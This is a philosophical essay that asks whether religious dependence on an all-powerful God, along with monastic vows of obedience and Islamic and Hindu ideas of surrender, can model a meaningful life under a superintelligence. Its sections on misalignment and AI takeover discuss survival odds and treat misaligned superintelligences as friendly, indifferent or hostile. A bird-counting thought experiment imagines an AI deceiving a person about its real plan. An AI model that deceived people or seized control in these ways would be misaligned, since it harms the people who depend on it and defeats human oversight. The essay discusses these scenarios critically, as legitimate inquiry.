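# Religious Dependence on an All-Powerful God as a Model for Meaning under Superintelligence

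## What would it mean to depend on a superintelligence as believers depend on God?

Believers understand religious dependence as owing their existence and everything in their lives to a God whose will nobody can resist or replace. Jews, Christians and Muslims have thought about this dependence for centuries, and many count it among the things that give their lives meaning. Artificial intelligence (AI) may create a condition that looks similar at first. If people build machines far more capable than themselves and lose control of them, the survivors will live under decisions they cannot overrule. Whether people could learn anything about such a life from religious experience depends on how alike the two conditions are.

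### Surviving without power

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in practically every kind of thinking and planning, and so could overpower them. None exists yet. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public call to prohibit developing such systems for now, notes that many leading AI companies say they aim to build one in the coming decade.

The main worry is misaligned AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to act against what humans intend or value, or against their norms. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. Developers may specify the wrong goal, or they may specify the right one but the system learns a different goal that works well in training and leads it astray after release. A misaligned AI can harm people without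 being hostile to them. In the standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people are in the way of a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible.

The idea that people might live on under such a machine dates back to at least 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported for *Life* magazine on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and interviewed Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI at MIT. Minsky said that once computers got control, people might never get it back and "would survive at their sufferance". He added the now well-known line, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

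Minsky meant the picture as a warning, but Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak welcomed it in 2015. He hoped humans would be "the family pet" and always be looked after, according to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*. He had even started feeding his dog filet steak, citing the principle "do unto others". His reasons for expecting such kindness were varied. Clever machines would realise that they need people, and that they have to preserve nature, which includes people. They would also help because humans were the "gods originally", as TIME's *Apple's Co-founder* (2015) reports.

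*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, has since made a more careful case for survival. An AI with all the power and no reason to spare anyone would probably kill people as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping them alive would slow that expansion only a little, probably by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even very slightly might therefore spare them. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction and would kill about half of the people then living, on average across the possible outcomes. The notes call the subject very speculative. The survivors might also live in grim conditions, such as in a shelter while the oceans boil.

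In Thompson's model, people can survive under a superintelligence that gives their welfare zero weight but wants things they produce. If it is patient and people have nowhere to flee, it takes only part of their output, because taking everything would shrink what it could take later. Thompson calls this a rational autocrat. The argument requires people to keep making something that the machine cannot get more cheaply without them, which looks doubtful. According to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), robots would do physical labour better and at lower cost, and a superintelligence would have no use for forced human thinking either. Wozniak's claim that "they need us" faces the same objection.

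Many people in the field reject this discussion as a distraction. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. On this view, hoping for survival is like drinking poison because a brilliant doctor might save you and leave you merely paralysed. Nobody has the evidence to settle the odds. Whatever they are, the question of meaning arises only in futures where people survive.

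*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over where civilisation goes. The loss is permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining that influence. Handing decisions to a machine is not enough, since people often delegate decisions and keep ways to change the rules. Someone whose life, goods and choices depend on what a stronger party decides, with no means of stopping it, lives at that party's discretion, whether treated well or badly.

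### Meaning and happiness

A dog given steak every night might be happy, but whether people in the dog's position could have meaningful lives is a separate question. Meaning is what makes a life significant or worthwhile beyond being pleasant. In *God, Soul and the Meaning of Life*, Metz (2019) distinguishes meaning from happiness with the example of a scientist slaving away to make a discovery about the nature of the universe, which may bring the scientist little happiness but a good deal of meaning.

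According to Metz, philosophers who call a life meaningful usually have several things in mind at once: that it makes sense or forms a story, deserves admiration, contains goods higher than animal pleasures, and realises a purpose or contributes to something beyond itself. Religious and secular thinkers largely agree on examples of what makes life meaningful, such as loving one's family, understanding the world and making art, but they disagree about why these count. Supernaturalism is the view that a meaningful life, or the fullest kind of one, requires God or an immortal soul. In one version, purpose theory, a life gains meaning by fulfilling a purpose that God has assigned.

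Metz also distinguishes the meaning of one person's life from the meaning of the human race as a whole, and neither implies the other. Losing control of civilisation would be a blow to humanity, but a woman who restores violins and loves her children might still have much of what gave her own life meaning.

### God, and dependence on God

Classical theism is the view that there is one God who is all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly good and dependent on nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of God*, theists largely agree on God's power, knowledge, goodness and presence everywhere, but dispute a number of other attributes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Western Concepts of God* describes this God as both the creator and the sustainer of the universe. Whatever exists continues to exist because God keeps it in being. In another of Thompson's scenarios,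 where the machine has no long-term stake in humanity, people still have some leverage because they can threaten to produce only what they need to subsist. Believers have no such leverage over the God of classical theism, who needs nothing from them.

Friedrich Schleiermacher, a German Protestant theologian of the early nineteenth century, gave the classic description of what it is like to depend on such a God. He held that the essence of piety is a "feeling of absolute dependence". As Adams (2005) explains in *Faith and religious knowledge*, people who have this feeling are aware that they did not make themselves as they are. This includes even their freedom, because they did not give themselves the power to act and choose. "God" is then the name for the "whence", the source of all this. Schleiermacher thought the feeling was an essential element of human nature, but Adams, who looked for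 it and had students look too, found it hard to be sure that it was there.

Schleiermacher argued that people are partly dependent on anything in the world and partly free in relation to it, because they can affect it in return, however weakly. They depend absolutely only on God, whom they cannot affect at all. A superintelligence would be part of the world, so by this definition human dependence on it would be relative, even if people had almost no influence over it. It is less clear whether such a small difference would matter to the people living under it.

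Schleiermacher writes about a feeling, but the Arabic word *islam* names an act. It means submission or surrender, here to God, and a Muslim is someone who submits. Believers submit with their bodies when they put their foreheads to the ground in prayer, and in daily speech when they add "if God wills" to their plans for next week. A person can depend on God without submitting, since even someone who rebels against God depends on God for the strength to rebel. The same could happen under a superintelligence, with everyone depending on it and some people refusing to submit.

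### Four ways a superintelligence might treat people

The God of classical theism has a fixed character, but "superintelligence" covers machines that would treat people in very different ways. A comparison with God that holds for one of these machines may fail for another. Four cases cover most of the important differences.

- A reliably good superintelligence knows what is good for people, acts on it, and will go on doing so. It might still overrule them, as a good doctor refuses a patient the wrong drug.
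- A friendly superintelligence has aims of its own. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, separates "aligned" AI, whose goals all fit with human ones, from "friendly" AI, which is generally well disposed to people but may have some goals that do not fit. Minsky's lucky pets live here. The family loves the dog, and the dog goes to the kennels when the family goes on holiday.
- An indifferent superintelligence merely spares people. It may find them useful, like Thompson's autocrat, or too cheap to be worth removing. Any good that they get from it is a side effect, and so is any harm.
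- A hostile superintelligence wants something bad for people, or wants to do things to them that they would hate. Redwood Research thinks this unlikely but possible, for instance if a machine's training left it with strange preferences about humans in particular.

Alignment researchers hope to build the reliably good machine. The other three are misaligned, though the friendly one perhaps only slightly. People who depended on such a machine might not know which of the four they had. An indifferent machine would look friendly as long as it had no use for the land they lived on, and a hostile one could have reasons to seem kind.

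### What the comparison has to show

God and a superintelligence invite comparison on six features.

| Feature | God in classical theism | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Unlimited, and holds everything in existence | Enough to overpower all humans, within the laws of physics and perhaps among rivals |
| Knowledge | Complete | Far beyond any human's, but open to error |
| Goodness | Perfect | Different in each of the four cases |
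| Maker or product | Made human beings | Human beings made it |
| Relationship | Hears and loves people, as believers hold | Could talk with everyone or ignore them all |
| Consent | Nobody agreed to be created, though many later choose to submit | A few organisations build it, and everyone else lives with the result |

Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's argument that God's goodness follows from God's knowledge and freedom, because a being that knows which action is best and cannot be swayed by irrational impulses will always do what is best. Thompson's superintelligence has vast ability but gives human welfare no weight. If Swinburne's argument applied to machines, a sufficiently intelligent one would be good, but people who fear misaligned AI assume that it does not apply.

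Consent is less one-sided than the table may suggest. Monks and nuns choose their obedience, and most believers at least come to endorse a dependence they never chose. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds such a system. That would be a form of consent, though voters would be giving it on behalf of children not yet born.

In an argument from analogy, we infer that because two things are alike in some ways, what is true of one is probably true of the other. The relevant likenesses are the features that made it true of the first, and the number of likenesses matters little. A patient under anaesthetic is wholly in the surgeon's power and usually benefits, but the benefit comes from the surgeon's skill and wish to heal, and the patient has consented. A mugger with a knife also has power over someone, but without the skill, the wish to heal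 or the consent. The surgeon's case therefore doesn't show that being in someone's power is good for people. The same standard applies when Luck reasons in the other direction, from superintelligence to God. Luck asks whether the two are "relevantly similar", so that Robert Sparrow's complaint that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master also holds against God.

It is often hard to say whether believers' lives get their meaning from God or from religious faith and community. In his book, Metz asks how God's existence might give life meaning, and sets aside what faith or belonging to a congregation might contribute whether or not God exists. The two sources of meaning would carry over to AI differently. If a widow's life has meaning because a perfectly good creator loves her, an indifferent machine could not replace that love. But if her life has meaning because she sings in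 the choir and visits the sick, the machine need not resemble God at all, as long as it doesn't disrupt those activities.

Some philosophers think that an all-powerful overseer would make human life worse, so for them a superintelligence with less than total power might be an improvement on God. Because a difference from God may be an advantage, each feature needs its own test. The test is to take a theory, a vow or a habit from which believers say they draw meaning, find out which of the six features it relies on, and determine in which of the four cases a superintelligence would have those features.

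## Does a purpose given by a higher power make a life meaningful?

A superintelligence could give people tasks, and some of those living at its discretion would probably be glad to have one. Purpose theory is the religious view that bears most directly on whether such a task could give a life meaning. It holds that people's lives are meaningful to the extent that they fulfil a purpose God has assigned them.

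Purpose theory holds that a person must fulfil the purpose God assigned for their life to have meaning, and most purpose theorists add that they must do so by free choice. The theory doesn't claim that God exists, so an atheist could accept it, but would then have to conclude that nobody's life has any meaning. In what Metz calls the "pure" version, doing what God asks makes a life meaningful whether or not a reward in heaven follows.

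Purpose theorists disagree about what God wants. Christians usually say God wants people to love him and their neighbours, and Muslims usually point to the five pillars of Islam. Some philosophers think God has a different purpose for each person. In *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, Metz (2000) doesn't think the theory fails if nobody can find out what the purpose is. Utilitarians often can't tell which action will have the best results either, and philosophers still take utilitarianism seriously.

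### With God or without

Extreme supernaturalists think that no life has any meaning unless God or a soul exists. Moderate supernaturalists think that people could find some meaning in a purely physical world, but that a greater or deeper kind requires God or a soul. When extreme supernaturalists call God necessary, they mean that meaning consists in a relationship with God, not only that God is a precondition for it. Metz (2021) points out in *The meanings of God* that people also need oxygen to live meaningful lives, but nobody thinks that meaning consists in a relationship with oxygen.

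On the extreme view, if there is no God, then "Gandhi and the wastrel each score a flat zero," as the philosopher T. J. Mawson puts it in a passage that Metz quotes. Many religious philosophers can't believe this and have moved to the moderate view. In *Supernaturalist analytic existentialism*, Metz gives Clifford Williams as an example. Williams argues that if God exists, people can truly belong in the universe because someone in it cares about their suffering. They can also please God, and feel gratitude and awe that have a real object. Metz grants all this but adds that anyone who can please God can also disappoint God, which might make their life less meaningful.

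If extreme supernaturalism is true, a superintelligence can't create meaning, and it can destroy meaning only by keeping people from whatever relates them to God. If extreme supernaturalism is true and there is no God or soul, life already has no meaning to destroy. On the moderate view, love, understanding and art have some meaning of their own, and a superintelligence might add to it or take it away.

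### Craig on absurdity

William Lane Craig, an American Christian philosopher, is the best-known defender of the claim that life without God is absurd. *The Absurdity of Life Without God (Craig)*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Colorado, outlines his argument, which starts from death: each person dies, the Sun will swallow the Earth in about five billion years, and the universe will end as scattered dead, cold stars.

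Craig argues that a meaningful life requires God as well as immortality. *Theism and the Meaning of Life* (Di Muzio, 2006) quotes his story of a marooned astronaut who has a vial of poison and a vial of immortality potion. The astronaut decides to die, drinks the potion by mistake, and faces a meaningless life without end. Craig says that without God, nobody intended human beings to exist, and man is "just a lump of slime that evolved into rationality", with no more purpose than an insect.

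Craig is talking about "ultimate" meaning. On his website, Reasonable Faith, he allows that people can have subsidiary purposes without God, but holds that ultimately nothing would matter. He also insists that meaning depends on whether God exists, not on whether anyone believes it. In 2025 he wrote that atheists' lives are full of meaning because God exists, whether they know it or not.

Stephen Maitzen replies in *On God and Our Ultimate Purpose* that the idea of an ultimate purpose makes no sense, even if God exists. He builds on Thomas Nagel's observation that a person can step back from any purpose, however large, and ask what its point is. Betenson, in an article titled after the dictionary definition of *'Futile'*, objects instead to Craig's wish for God to guarantee that justice wins in the end. Betenson argues that if God guarantees it, nothing people do affects whether it happens.

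Another argument for purpose theory starts with values such as kindness, knowledge and creativity, which seem to be worth more than pleasure. Craig, John Cottingham and others argue that these higher values come from God's nature, so a generous person shares a little in that nature. Metz replies that meaning might be like mental health. Mental health is good in itself, and worth keeping even if mania would feel better, yet psychologists can explain what it is without mentioning God.

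Craig's point about slime is a separate argument that humanity has meaning only if a creator meant it to exist. This argument looks weak, because we don't ask whether Einstein's parents planned him when we judge whether his life was meaningful. And Metz notes that if people only need a well-meaning creator, the creator could be benevolent aliens rather than God.

### Food for space travellers

Purpose theorists have to explain why fulfilling a bad purpose would not make a life meaningful. Robert Nozick, and Thomas Nagel before him, imagined that human beings exist to be food for intergalactic travellers. Someone who let the travellers eat them would fulfil this purpose perfectly, but hardly anyone thinks that would make their life meaningful. Giving money to the poor does seem meaningful. The difference appears to lie in what the purpose is, not in who assigned it.

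The usual reply is that a perfectly good God could never assign such a purpose. That is fair, but it shows only that God's purposes are always good. To show that people need God, purpose theorists must add that good purposes couldn't come from anywhere else, which returns them to the argument about the source of value. Without that addition, God's goodness gives people reason to trust the purpose he assigns, but it isn't what makes that purpose give life meaning.

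Affolter (2007), in *Human nature as God's purpose*, denies that being food would be people's purpose just because a creator had designed them as ideal food for the travellers, nutritious and easy to catch. A purpose has to fit a life so closely that anyone who discovered it could hardly make sense of that life without it. He allows that there might be intelligent creatures whose lives had meaning as food, but their intelligence would have to differ from ours in ways he can't imagine.

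### Paper-knives and servants

Even a good purpose might be insulting. Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism is a Humanism*, compares God's idea of a human being to an artisan's idea of a paper-knife. An artisan knows what a paper-knife is for before making it, and if God is what Sartre calls a "supernal artisan", then God knew what people were for before making them. Sartre was an atheist, and thought that people exist first and work out what they are for afterwards.

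In a 1957 lecture in Canberra, Kurt Baier argued that a God who assigned people purposes would fail to respect them. He compared this to a guest at a garden party who asks a man in servant's livery, "What are you for?" The question insults the man by reducing him to "a gadget, a domestic animal, or perhaps a slave". Baier borrows from Immanuel Kant the principle that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means to one's own ends. He concludes that a God who assigned purposes would violate this principle and so couldn't be perfectly good. His objection applies even if the purpose is in people's interests, because he thinks being assigned one is degrading whether or not it is harmful.

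The first of several charges Metz answers is that God coerces people by threatening them with hell. Metz replies that some threats are respectful. A state that punishes criminals because they deserve it also threatens everyone else as a side effect, without wronging them. But nobody could deserve infinite punishment for a finite crime, so Metz thinks purpose theorists have to give up the idea of everlasting hell.

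God might also exploit people by offering them heaven, since mortals can't turn down eternal bliss, just as a starving woman can't turn down food. Metz says whether such an offer is exploitative depends on what she has to do for the food. Demanding sex or a kidney is exploitation, but it is much less clear that asking her to work part-time in a soup kitchen is, and living a moral life seems closer to working in the soup kitchen.

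Baier's servant faces neither a threat nor a bribe, only contempt. Metz answers that God could ask. God might explain that people exist in order to be good, but that nobody can force them to be, so God can only request it, perhaps with a "please". A father could tell his grown-up daughter something similar about why he brought her up, and she needn't feel belittled. Metz (2013), in *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect*, makes the same point with a barber. A customer who pays for a haircut uses the barber as a means, but would have to hold a gun to his head to use him *merely* as a means. God could likewise avoid using people merely as a means by making "an offer that we could in fact refuse".

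The philosopher Sagid Salles thinks even a polite God would face a dilemma. If God gives everyone the same purpose, people unlucky in their genes or upbringing have less chance of fulfilling it, which is unfair. If God tailors the purpose to the person, a woman whose purpose is to be a human rights lawyer can't find as much meaning in becoming a pianist. Metz suggests that God could give everyone the same purpose and measure each person by how far they get with the abilities they have.

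These replies work only for an assigner who meets demanding conditions. It must not threaten, bribe or trick people, and it must have a reason to ask for their help. Metz argues that even an all-powerful God could have such a reason, because God can't do the logically impossible, and that includes making someone else's free moral choice for them. If God wants people to choose well freely, God has to leave the choice to them.

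### Can a timeless God have plans?

After defending purpose theory against Baier, Metz raises his own objection by asking what about God could make God the only source of meaning. He thinks it can't be goodness, power or knowledge, because people have some of each and God merely has more. It would have to be a property not found in nature. His candidates are being outside time, unchanging, unlimited, and "simple", meaning without parts. Such a being would depend on nothing and could never fall apart, and perhaps people could gain meaning by orienting their lives towards it.

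But such a being doesn't seem able to want anyone to do anything. Adopting a goal seems to be an event, and events take time and involve change. A God without parts could hardly have one purpose for bees and another for humans. Having one purpose rather than another is also a limit. So a God special enough to be the only source of meaning can't assign purposes. Metz offers this argument tentatively, and thinks believers might do better to look for meaning in worshipping God or in union with God after death.

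Affolter accepts the premise that God is timeless but disputes Metz's conception of a purpose. Metz writes as though a purpose were something God would like a person to do. Affolter takes it to be the end that makes sense of a person's whole life, and he argues that a timeless God could assign such a purpose.

Poettcker (2015), in *Defending the Purpose Theory of Meaning in Life*, disputes nearly every step of the objection. God may always have had a plan, and so never adopted it at a particular moment. A single act can have many effects, as when one signature starts a war, so a God without parts could still have a plan with parts. "Unlimited" might mean only that nothing outside God constrains God. Poettcker also thinks that Metz dismisses goodness too quickly, because God could not have failed to be good but humans could have, which is a difference in kind.

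Poettcker then offers his own purpose theory. In it, God is several persons who love one another, as Christians believe of the Trinity, and creates human beings to share in that love. A life has meaning if and only if the person freely accepts this purpose. Poettcker argues that nothing else could make a life meaningful, because only God can give things objective value. To illustrate, he imagines aliens who arrive after everyone has died and find banks full of worthless cash. The argument is weak. Cash had value only because people agreed to treat it as valuable, and it isn't obvious that the value of kindness also depends on agreement.

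As Metz reports it, *Why the divine purpose theory fails* (Attoe 2021) argues that we can't learn anything by asking what would follow if God gave us a purpose, because the evidence for God is no better than the evidence for a rainbow-coloured unicorn. Metz replies that we can know what would be true of things that don't exist. For example, a gadget that replaced the worst pains with a warning tickle would make people better off, and it would be wrong to use intelligent Martians for target practice. Attoe also objects that an assigned purpose makes a life valuable only as an instrument, and that an all-powerful, all-knowing God would have no need to assign one.

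Attoe's objection about unicorns is weaker when applied to a superintelligence, because companies are trying to build one. But a superintelligence might actually use people as instruments, which makes his objection about instruments stronger.

### Counting birds for a superintelligence

Suppose a superintelligence asks Ana, who lives beside an estuary, to count the wading birds every morning. The numbers matter to its plan, and a drone would frighten the birds away. Ana counts carefully for thirty years. Does this make her life meaningful?

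A superintelligence can't make a life meaningful in the way that God is supposed to. It has none of the four features that Metz thinks would make God unique, since it exists in time, can change, has limits, and runs on hardware with many parts. It also fails Poettcker's test, because even a reliably good superintelligence's goodness would depend on how its training went. At most, it could give Ana the sort of meaning she might get from a good employer. The philosopher Paul Slama, whose view Metz describes, thinks that modern Westerners have already transferred the idea of God's plan to the firm, where the board has a plan and the workers help to carry it out.

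A superintelligence didn't create Ana, just as an employer didn't create its staff. Her life probably has little less meaning because of this. The creator in Nozick's story made people for a purpose, and that didn't give their lives meaning. Creating someone for a purpose can even be wrong. Metz imagines a couple who have a child because they would like a musician in the family, and thinks this might be disrespectful even if they never push the child to practise. A superintelligence that bred people to count birds might be disrespectful in the same way. Some believers hold that God may use people as God likes because God made them and therefore owns them, but by that reasoning human beings would own the superintelligence.

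The worth of the plan matters much more. If the counts help to keep the estuary alive, Ana has done the same kind of good as a volunteer for a bird charity. If the superintelligence uses them to schedule draining the estuary for a paperclip factory, she has helped to wreck something valuable for something worthless. Extending the paperclip plan to other galaxies would make no difference. People sometimes say that God gives life meaning by making it part of a grand scheme, but Metz remarks that human beings could achieve that scale themselves with the spaceships in *Star Trek*.

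A misaligned AI could still have a worthwhile plan. A friendly AI might sometimes put wading birds before people, and Ana's work for it could still be worthwhile. An indifferent AI might have a good plan by luck. A hostile AI probably wouldn't have a good plan, though it could still give people harmless jobs.

Every misaligned AI lacks the kind of goodness that would let Ana take its plan on trust. She can't inspect the plan, and might not understand it if she could. A believer who can't see the point of God's purpose can still trust that a perfectly good God would not assign a bad one. Ana has only the superintelligence's word, and a superintelligence that was draining the estuary would have good reason to tell her it was saving the birds.

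Whether a higher power is good also affects how it gets people to adopt its purpose. Metz's polite God makes a request and respects the answer. An indifferent superintelligence would ask, pay, threaten or deceive, whichever was easiest. Even if it has only ever asked nicely, Ana may wonder what happens to people who say no, because she depends on it for her food. Whether such power wrongs her even if the superintelligence never uses it is a separate question.

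In one respect Ana is better off than the believer in Betenson's objection. Her superintelligence is not all-powerful, so her counts affect whether its plan succeeds. But it needs only the counts, and one day it will build a drone quiet enough to replace her. If Metz is right about free choice, God can never replace the people whose choices God wants.

Craig says that what counts is whether God exists, not whether people believe it. The same would apply to the plan. Ana might spend thirty years counting birds, sure that she was saving the estuary, and be wrong. The counting would then be worthwhile only for what didn't depend on the plan, which is that she got to know the birds and taught her grandson to tell a dunlin from a knot.

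## What do people who vow obedience gain and lose?

Ana counts birds for a superintelligence but otherwise runs her own life, whereas a Benedictine monk promises to obey his abbot until he dies, because he believes that giving up his own will brings him closer to God. Monks and nuns have lived like this for about fifteen hundred years, long enough to learn a good deal about how it affects people.

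Benedict of Nursia composed his Rule in Italy in about 530 from earlier collections, and it shaped communal monastic life throughout the West, according to *The Rule of St. Benedict* in Fordham's Medieval Sourcebook. Early in *The Rule of Saint Benedict*, a modern English translation from Saint John's Abbey, Benedict addresses anyone ready to "give up your own will, once and for all". When a superior gives an order, monks should drop whatever they are doing and carry it out as if God had given it. A monk who obeys while grumbling in his heart earns punishment instead of a reward.

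Benedict describes the training as a ladder of humility with twelve steps. A monk starts with fear, reminding himself that God sees everything he does and that angels report on him every hour. Higher up he stops taking pleasure in getting his own way, puts up with unjust treatment without trying to escape, and tells the abbot his sinful thoughts. On the seventh step he is convinced that he is worth less than everyone else. At the top, the things he once did from dread of hell take no effort, and he does them out of love for Christ and "delight in virtue."

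Benedict thinks monks eventually come to love a life they once had to force themselves to live. A suspicious reader might reply that a man who has spent years learning that he is worthless will naturally stop complaining. We can't tell which of them is right from Benedict's ladder of humility alone. We also need to know how the monk came to be on it and what his superior is allowed to do to him.

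### Joining and leaving

Benedict makes it hard to join. A newcomer must keep knocking at the door for four or five days and endure a harsh reception. He then lives with the other novices under an older monk, who tells him plainly about the hardships ahead. After two months the community reads him the whole Rule and tells him, "If you can keep it, come in. If not, feel free to leave." They read it to him again six months later, and once more four months after that.

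After that year he writes out his promise by hand and lays it on the altar. From then on he is no longer free to leave, and he owns nothing, not even his own body. But Benedict expected that some monks would leave anyway, so the monastery keeps each new monk's old clothes in the wardrobe for him to wear if he goes.

Some members never chose the life. Benedict allows parents to offer a young son to the monastery by wrapping his hand in the altar cloth together with the written promise. Wealthy parents also swear never to give him any property, so that the hope of an inheritance doesn't tempt him to leave. He would grow up with the same prayers, companions and abbot as a man who joined as an adult, but without the year that man had to think about his decision. Children born under a superintelligence would be in much the same position.

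### What the abbot may not do

The abbot has enormous power. He can have stubborn monks beaten, no monk may take another's side against him, and monks must obey him even if he doesn't practise what he preaches. But in Saint John's Abbey's translation, Benedict warns him against behaving "as though he had the power to do whatever he wished". He must keep the Rule himself, and he may not command anything that departs from God's instructions. He makes the important decisions, but he first has to call the whole community together and hear everyone's advice, because God often reveals the better course to the younger monks.

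The monks elect their abbot. If they choose someone who will go along with their vices, the bishop, neighbouring abbots or local Christians must put someone better in charge. Benedict also tells the abbot repeatedly that he will have to answer to God for every monk in his care.

A short chapter of the Rule of Saint Benedict deals with impossible orders. A monk who receives one should accept it. If it is too much for him, he should pick a good moment and patiently explain why he can't do it. If the abbot still insists, the monk must accept that this is best for him and obey, trusting in God's help.

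### Like a lifeless body

A thousand years later Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, asked for even more. The order's *Constitutions* tell a Jesuit to let his superior guide him "as if he were a lifeless body", or like an old man's walking stick. Nies (2023), in *Obedience in the Church and in the Society of Jesus*, traces the image of the dead body to the Franciscans. Ignatius's secretary, Juan Alfonso de Polanco, used it in a 1551 letter.

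In *Ignatius on Obedience*, a 1553 letter to the Jesuits in Portugal, Ignatius of Loyola says that merely doing what the superior commands hardly deserves the name of obedience. A Jesuit should also want what his superior wants and, at the highest level, think what he thinks. Ignatius knew that people can't believe things on command, so he asks them to lean towards the superior's opinion only where the evidence leaves room for doubt. He wants this agreement partly because someone who thinks an order is foolish won't obey it cheerfully for long and will have no peace of mind while he does. He holds up the example of Abba John, an early monk who watered a dry stick for a year because he had been told to.

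There were also practical reasons for complete obedience. The Portuguese Jesuits had split into factions, and about thirty men left during the unrest. Nies points out that complete obedience let the superior settle such conflicts and helped a young order that was growing quickly across the world decide faster.

Ignatius sets limits on obedience. Jesuits should obey unless an order is obviously sinful, and a man who disagrees may pray about it and then make his case, as long as he will be content with either answer. He doesn't have to think his superior is wise or good, because he trusts Christ, who "cannot be deceived and will not deceive you", to make up for whatever the superior lacks. Without that belief, he would have no reason to assume an order is good when he can't see its point.

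Dom Dysmas de Lassus, the head of the austere Carthusian order, rejects the idea that obedience can extend to a person's opinions. *Wounds in the Body*, Devlin's review of de Lassus's book on abuse in religious life, quotes his example of an abbot who expects rain. The abbot can tell a monk to bring the chairs inside, but he can't tell him to think that it will rain. Ignatius might answer that if rain is uncertain, the monk should lean towards the abbot's view. De Lassus seems to have the stronger argument, because a monk who practises agreeing with his abbot about small things may lose the ability to notice when the abbot is wrong about something serious. He would then struggle to recognise the obvious sin that is supposed to be the limit of his obedience.

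### Monkeys and kittens

People can also surrender to God directly, without an abbot. Muslims call trust in God *tawakkul*, and the medieval theologian al-Ghazali divides it into stages. Fons Vitae's *Faith in Divine Unity and Trust in Divine Providence* describes how he compares a person at the middle stage to a child who runs to his mother for everything and screams when he needs something. At the highest stage, the person is like a child who knows that his mother is looking for him whether he screams or not, and he no longer asks God for things. Sufis, the mystics of Islam, also compared perfect trust to a corpse in the hands of the person washing it, centuries before the Jesuits wrote of a lifeless body.

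Al-Ghazali's *Revival of Religious Learnings* includes a story about a man whose mother made him swear to see a healer after a scorpion stung his hand. He kept his oath by going to the healer, but he held out the hand that had not been stung. Muslims disagree about how far trust in God should replace ordinary effort, and many would have let the healer treat the sting.

The Sri Vaishnavas, Hindus of southern India who worship Vishnu together with the goddess Sri, split over a similar question. Carman (1987) explains in *Śrī Vaiṣṇavas* that both sides believe God's grace saves people and that people should solemnly surrender to God. The theologian Vedanta Desika held that the act of surrender gives God an occasion to save someone. His contemporary Pillai Lokacarya thought it presumptuous to suppose that people contribute anything to their salvation, and held that surrender only acknowledges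 what God has already done.

Lokacarya's followers compared the soul in Desika's theology to a baby monkey, which has to cling to its mother, and the soul in their own to a kitten, whose mother picks it up by the scruff. These comparisons come from one side of the argument, so they may not be quite fair to the other.

Mumme's *Major Themes in the Theological Difference Between Manavalamamuni and Vedanta Desika* sets out Desika's serious objection to the kitten view. If God saves people for no reason, he could have saved everyone already. He hasn't, so he must be favouring some people and being cruel to the rest. Desika concluded that God waits for people to act. The kitten school accepted that God is unpredictable and might turn away a sinner who came to him for refuge, but replied that accusing God of cruelty is like falling over in the street and blaming your mother. This reply will satisfy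 people who already believe that God loves them as a mother does, but it gives others no reason to believe it.

In practice the two sides live much alike. Carman notes that both fill their days with rituals and social obligations, although neither thinks these earn salvation.

Al-Ghazali's child and Lokacarya's kitten can both relax because their mothers love them. But a kitten also needs no effort to be carried off by a hawk. If people under a superintelligence stopped relying on their own efforts, they would need to know whether it cared about them or would harm them.

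### What monks and nuns report

*Impossible Things* (Vultus Christi, 2010) describes nearly forty years of trying to live by Benedict's Rule "(however badly)" and an admiration for it that grew with age. A nun whom de Lassus quotes, in a passage that Devlin reproduces, instead came to feel "like a dead tree" with only the trunk left. When she told her superiors, they were delighted and said that God was pruning her for heaven.

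There is little research on whether monks and nuns do well. *Work Engagement and Flourishing at Work Among Nuns* (2018) describes earlier research that divided spiritual wellbeing into belief in God and a sense of vocation and purpose. The sense of purpose strongly influenced job satisfaction, but belief in God had very little effect. This might mean that much of what makes religious work satisfying doesn't depend on God. But job satisfaction is a narrow measure of how a life is going, and if nearly everyone in a sample believes in God, belief can't explain much of the difference between them.

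*Factor analysis, emotional experience and behavioral feedback of contemporary Chinese youth* (2025) uses material from an online question-and-answer community to study young people who stayed briefly in monasteries. It reports that they felt calmer and more content, and valued the companionship. But the study has no comparison group, and people who write about a retreat online may not be typical of those who go. The young people also went home afterwards, so the study offers little evidence about lifelong vows.

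All such research has a selection problem. People who enter a convent are unusually likely to want that kind of life, and many who turn out to hate it leave, so a survey of the nuns who remain over-represents those who like it. Data on how many people leave, when and why would help, but even perfect data would describe only people who had volunteered. Under a superintelligence that nobody chose, the people who hated the arrangement would have to stay. Experiments on people who lose control against their will come closer to that situation.

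### When obedience goes wrong

The German theologian Doris Reisinger survived abuse as a member of a religious community. *Safer spaces* (Glatz, 2022) reports that she finds people's readiness to give up everything for Christ "wonderful" but "so easily abused and exploited".

In the Sodalicio, a Catholic society that Luis Figari founded in Peru in 1971, leaders ordered members to count beans or pile up stones to teach them unquestioning obedience, and humiliated or punished those who failed. At least half the members of one of its two women's branches needed treatment for depression or related illnesses. Pope Francis dissolved the society in 2025.

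An order to count beans is hard to tell apart from an order to water a dry stick. Ignatius admired Abba John for not asking whether the order was worthwhile, and Figari could quote official church texts on obedience to support his own authority. Whether the task is pointless may therefore matter less than who sets it, what he wants and whether anyone can stop him.

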